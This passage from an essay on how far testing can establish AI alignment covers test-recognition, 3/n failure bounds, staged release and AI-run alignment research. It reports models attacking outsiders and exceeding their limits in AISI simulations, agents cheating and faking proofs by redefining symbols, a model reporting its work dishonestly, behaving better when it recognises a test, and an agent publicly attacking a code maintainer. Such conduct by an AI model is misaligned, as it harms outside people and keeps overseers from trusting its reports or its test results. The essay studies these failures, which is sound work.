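GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. OpenAI's rate did rise with each model in the table, while Anthropic's rose to 60% and then fell almost to zero.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic suggests that better training contributed to this decline. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of being tested in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but later Claude models did so much more often.

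Suppose a model always behaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves at a rate u when it doesn't. If it recognises a share q of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of

(1 − q) × u

If u is 60% and q is 95%, the measured rate would be 3%. The rate could therefore fall from 60% to 3% without any change in what the model does when it thinks the situation is real. For recognition alone to bring the rate down to Mythos 5.1's 0.3%, q would have to be 99.5%. Training therefore probably accounts for part of the drop, though a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

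Leike has more direct evidence, from an earlier model. His team removed a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested. The model became much less suspicious and much less misaligned. If its good behaviour had depended on recognising tests, it should have behaved worse. Nobody has reported the same experiment on the models in AISI's study.

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, because some models write that they are in a simulation when they aren't.

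### What a clean record can establish

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

3/n

The distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for driverless cars comes from the same formula. Opus 5.5's 84 honest reports in Vaid's experiments show only that its cheating rate in that setting is probably below 3.6%. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Even that might not be enough, since a model that handles 100 million tasks a day could still fail up to 100 times a day.

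Software has an advantage over cars here because a service of that size completes three million tasks in about 43 minutes. But reviewers have to notice the failures, and if they catch only one in ten, reaching the same bound takes 30 million trials with no detected failure. The trials must also be independent, but Vaid's agents did not meet that condition, because one agent's cheating made further cheating more likely.

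A bigger difficulty is that the bound holds only for conditions like those of the tests. After four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity for others. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found none as serious, which leaves a rate of about one serious incident per 120 million records. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 went outside its limits in 21% of runs. The two figures count different things, but much of the gap must come from the conditions, because in most of the 481 million records the model had no reason or opportunity to break into anything.

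The theory-first argument begins with a limit of testing. Developers can run as many trials as they like on a system that people can stop, but the 3/n bound from those trials doesn't cover what a system will do once people can't stop it. To apply the bound there, developers need some reason to think the two situations are alike in the ways that matter. A theory could supply one, and so could a long series of models in which each model's results correctly predicted the next model's.

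### Releasing models in stages

Developers try to build such a series by testing each model, releasing it to more people or with more freedom if it passes, and correcting what goes wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

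This is how supporters of staged release say it should work. The tests found a problem while the model was still inside the company, and OpenAI lost a product but nobody was hurt. Failures after release have also been small enough to learn from. Anthropic (2026) described one in which the maintainer of a software library rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. AISI responded to its own incident by cutting off internet access in its hacking tests.

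However, GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests openly. A model that recognised the tests and behaved well in them might have passed. Developers may also release a model despite a bad result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models had in the institute's pre-release tests, and OpenAI still released it.

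Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision and for earlier pauses in development, but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide. A company under more commercial pressure might apply a lower standard, and no theory of alignment would solve that problem.

Staged release also works only if danger grows in steps small enough for each stage to give warning of the next. AISI's results are mixed. The rate of attempted attacks jumped from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, which nobody would have predicted from the falling failure rates of earlier Claude models. Anthropic's later models did far better within months. That correction was fast compared with those for boilers and airliners, but it came after an attack on a real person, and people could learn from the attack because it failed.

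Yudkowsky's claim that the decisive failure comes only once is about a system capable of a successful attack too large for anyone to recover from. None of the 2026 incidents directly tests that claim, but they do show that some warning signs appear early. He expected early warning signs for only part of the problem.

### Getting AI to do the research

Leike thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and aligned well enough that they trust it to do that research. People could still understand its work, because it would be working in their field at about their level. He argues that if people can solve the problem at all, such a model could too.

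He thinks this is close. During 2025 Claude took over nearly all the programming on Anthropic's alignment team, and most of the work of auditing models and reading records of their actions. In an informal poll, managers of alignment research said they would rather lose 10 to 25% of their staff than lose AI help. Other researchers now rely on AI too. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 to run their simulated scenarios, Vaid used language models to judge whether agents had cheated, and Anthropic had Claude search 9.2 million records for incidents.

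AI can take over research most easily where there is a score, and Leike lists several areas of alignment that have one. One measure is the performance gap recovered, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023 to study how weak supervisors can train stronger systems. They train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, and compare it with the same strong model trained on correct answers:

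(trained on weak answers − weak model) / (trained on correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 81% when it learns from the weak one and 90% when it learns from correct answers, the strong model has recovered 70% of the gap (21 of 30 percentage points). An AI can try thousands of training methods and score each one this way. But researchers can calculate the score only for questions with known answers, so they still have to assume that the best-scoring method will also work on questions without known answers.

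Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", which need judgment and have no clear right answer. Alignment research is one of these tasks. He suggests training models specifically on research taste, or letting them try a great many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments until people trust the results.

A reader replied under his essay that repetition won't help if all the researchers make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they could all miss it one time in ten. The reader added that judgment is part of every step of research, down to which results a model plots, so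 people can't isolate the parts that need judgment and check only those.

Nobody has yet measured how often different models make the same mistakes in alignment research. Companies could reduce the risk of missing shared mistakes by having models from rival developers check each other's work, though those models may still share some mistakes because they learned from much of the same text.

### Which theorem means "aligned"?

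The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that AI could also supply the missing theory itself. Yudkowsky, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, said the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He considers this bad news, because one can also test whether an AI has got better at making AI. If he is right, the same methods will speed up capabilities more than alignment, since developers can measure capabilities more reliably. Leike shares part of this worry. He wrote that automated research might improve AI so quickly that it would leave little time to work out how to align it.

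The mathematical parts of alignment can be tested definitively. If somebody states a theorem about how debaters behave, or about when an agent will let people switch it off, an AI can look for a proof and Lean can check it. Agent foundations was short of people for years, and AI could now do a great deal of the field's work.

But somebody has to know which theorem to ask for. The Riemann hypothesis has an agreed formal statement, but there is no agreed statement of what it means for an AI system to be aligned. If someone had asked a machine to design an agent and prove that it gains nothing by interfering with its off switch, Armstrong's adjustment to the agent's score would have met the request. Checking the proof in Lean would not have revealed that the agent had no incentive to repair a broken switch, because the theorem didn't cover repairs.

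An AI under pressure to produce proofs may also exploit a gap between the theorem people meant and the one the checker tests. The Next Web's article *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that got false proofs accepted by redefining the symbols in a theorem.

AI could also help to find better definitions. It could search for an agent that satisfies a proposed definition of safety and still does something terrible. People could check each counterexample, provided they could recognise the harm. A definition that survived years of such attacks would deserve some trust, as the AES cipher does. Progress on alignment would then look less like the Riemann proof and more like cryptography, where researchers spent decades finding out what their definitions had left out.

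Full alignment may not need a theorem. The guaranteed-safety proposal requires a theorem only about a particular system in a particular setting, such as an insulin pump. AI-written proofs could soon be practical for such cases, but they won't help where nobody can yet state what counts as harm.

### What might change people's minds

Researchers who report progress on alignment are still cautious about it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also been better aligned by several measures, but that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes. Leike says he has never been more optimistic, but he also writes that researchers have so far been working "on easy mode" and that aligning systems whose actions people can't understand is an unsolved problem.

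Ryan Greenblatt, whose program-writing method did well on the ARC puzzles, thinks the outcome depends heavily on effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports his view that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to 7%. That is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's estimate, but regulators would not accept anything close to that level of risk for an airliner.

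On the other side, a reply to *alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, a post from November 2025, disputed that researchers have so little evidence about the hard parts. The commenter argued that pessimists before 2020 had expected artificial intelligence to look like ruthless optimisation, whereas today's models behave much more like people, and thinks this failed prediction should make the pessimists less confident. Mythos 5 complicates the argument because in July it pursued its task fairly ruthlessly, though it also made excuses for doing so, as people do.

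Leike changed his mind when the failures he feared in early 2025 became rarer. His essay doesn't name a result that would change it back, but he thinks that models recognising tests explains only a small part of the improvement, and that AI will reach the level of a human researcher gradually. His case would be much weaker if the newest models behaved much worse once developers stopped them from recognising tests, or if abilities jumped so far between models that people could no longer follow the work.

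Yudkowsky's view is harder to test, because he expects weaker systems to behave well and doesn't think it will last. More clean audits won't change his mind, and given his premises, they shouldn't. Researchers could get evidence on his view by trying to predict how alignment will change as systems get stronger. Before training a more capable model, a company could publish a forecast of how often the model will attack outsiders in tests it doesn't recognise as tests, and say what result would make the company stop. A run of accurate forecasts, especially across big jumps in ability, would weaken the premise that stronger systems behave in ways nobody can foresee. The jump to 60% with Mythos 5 is the kind of surprise that supports that premise.
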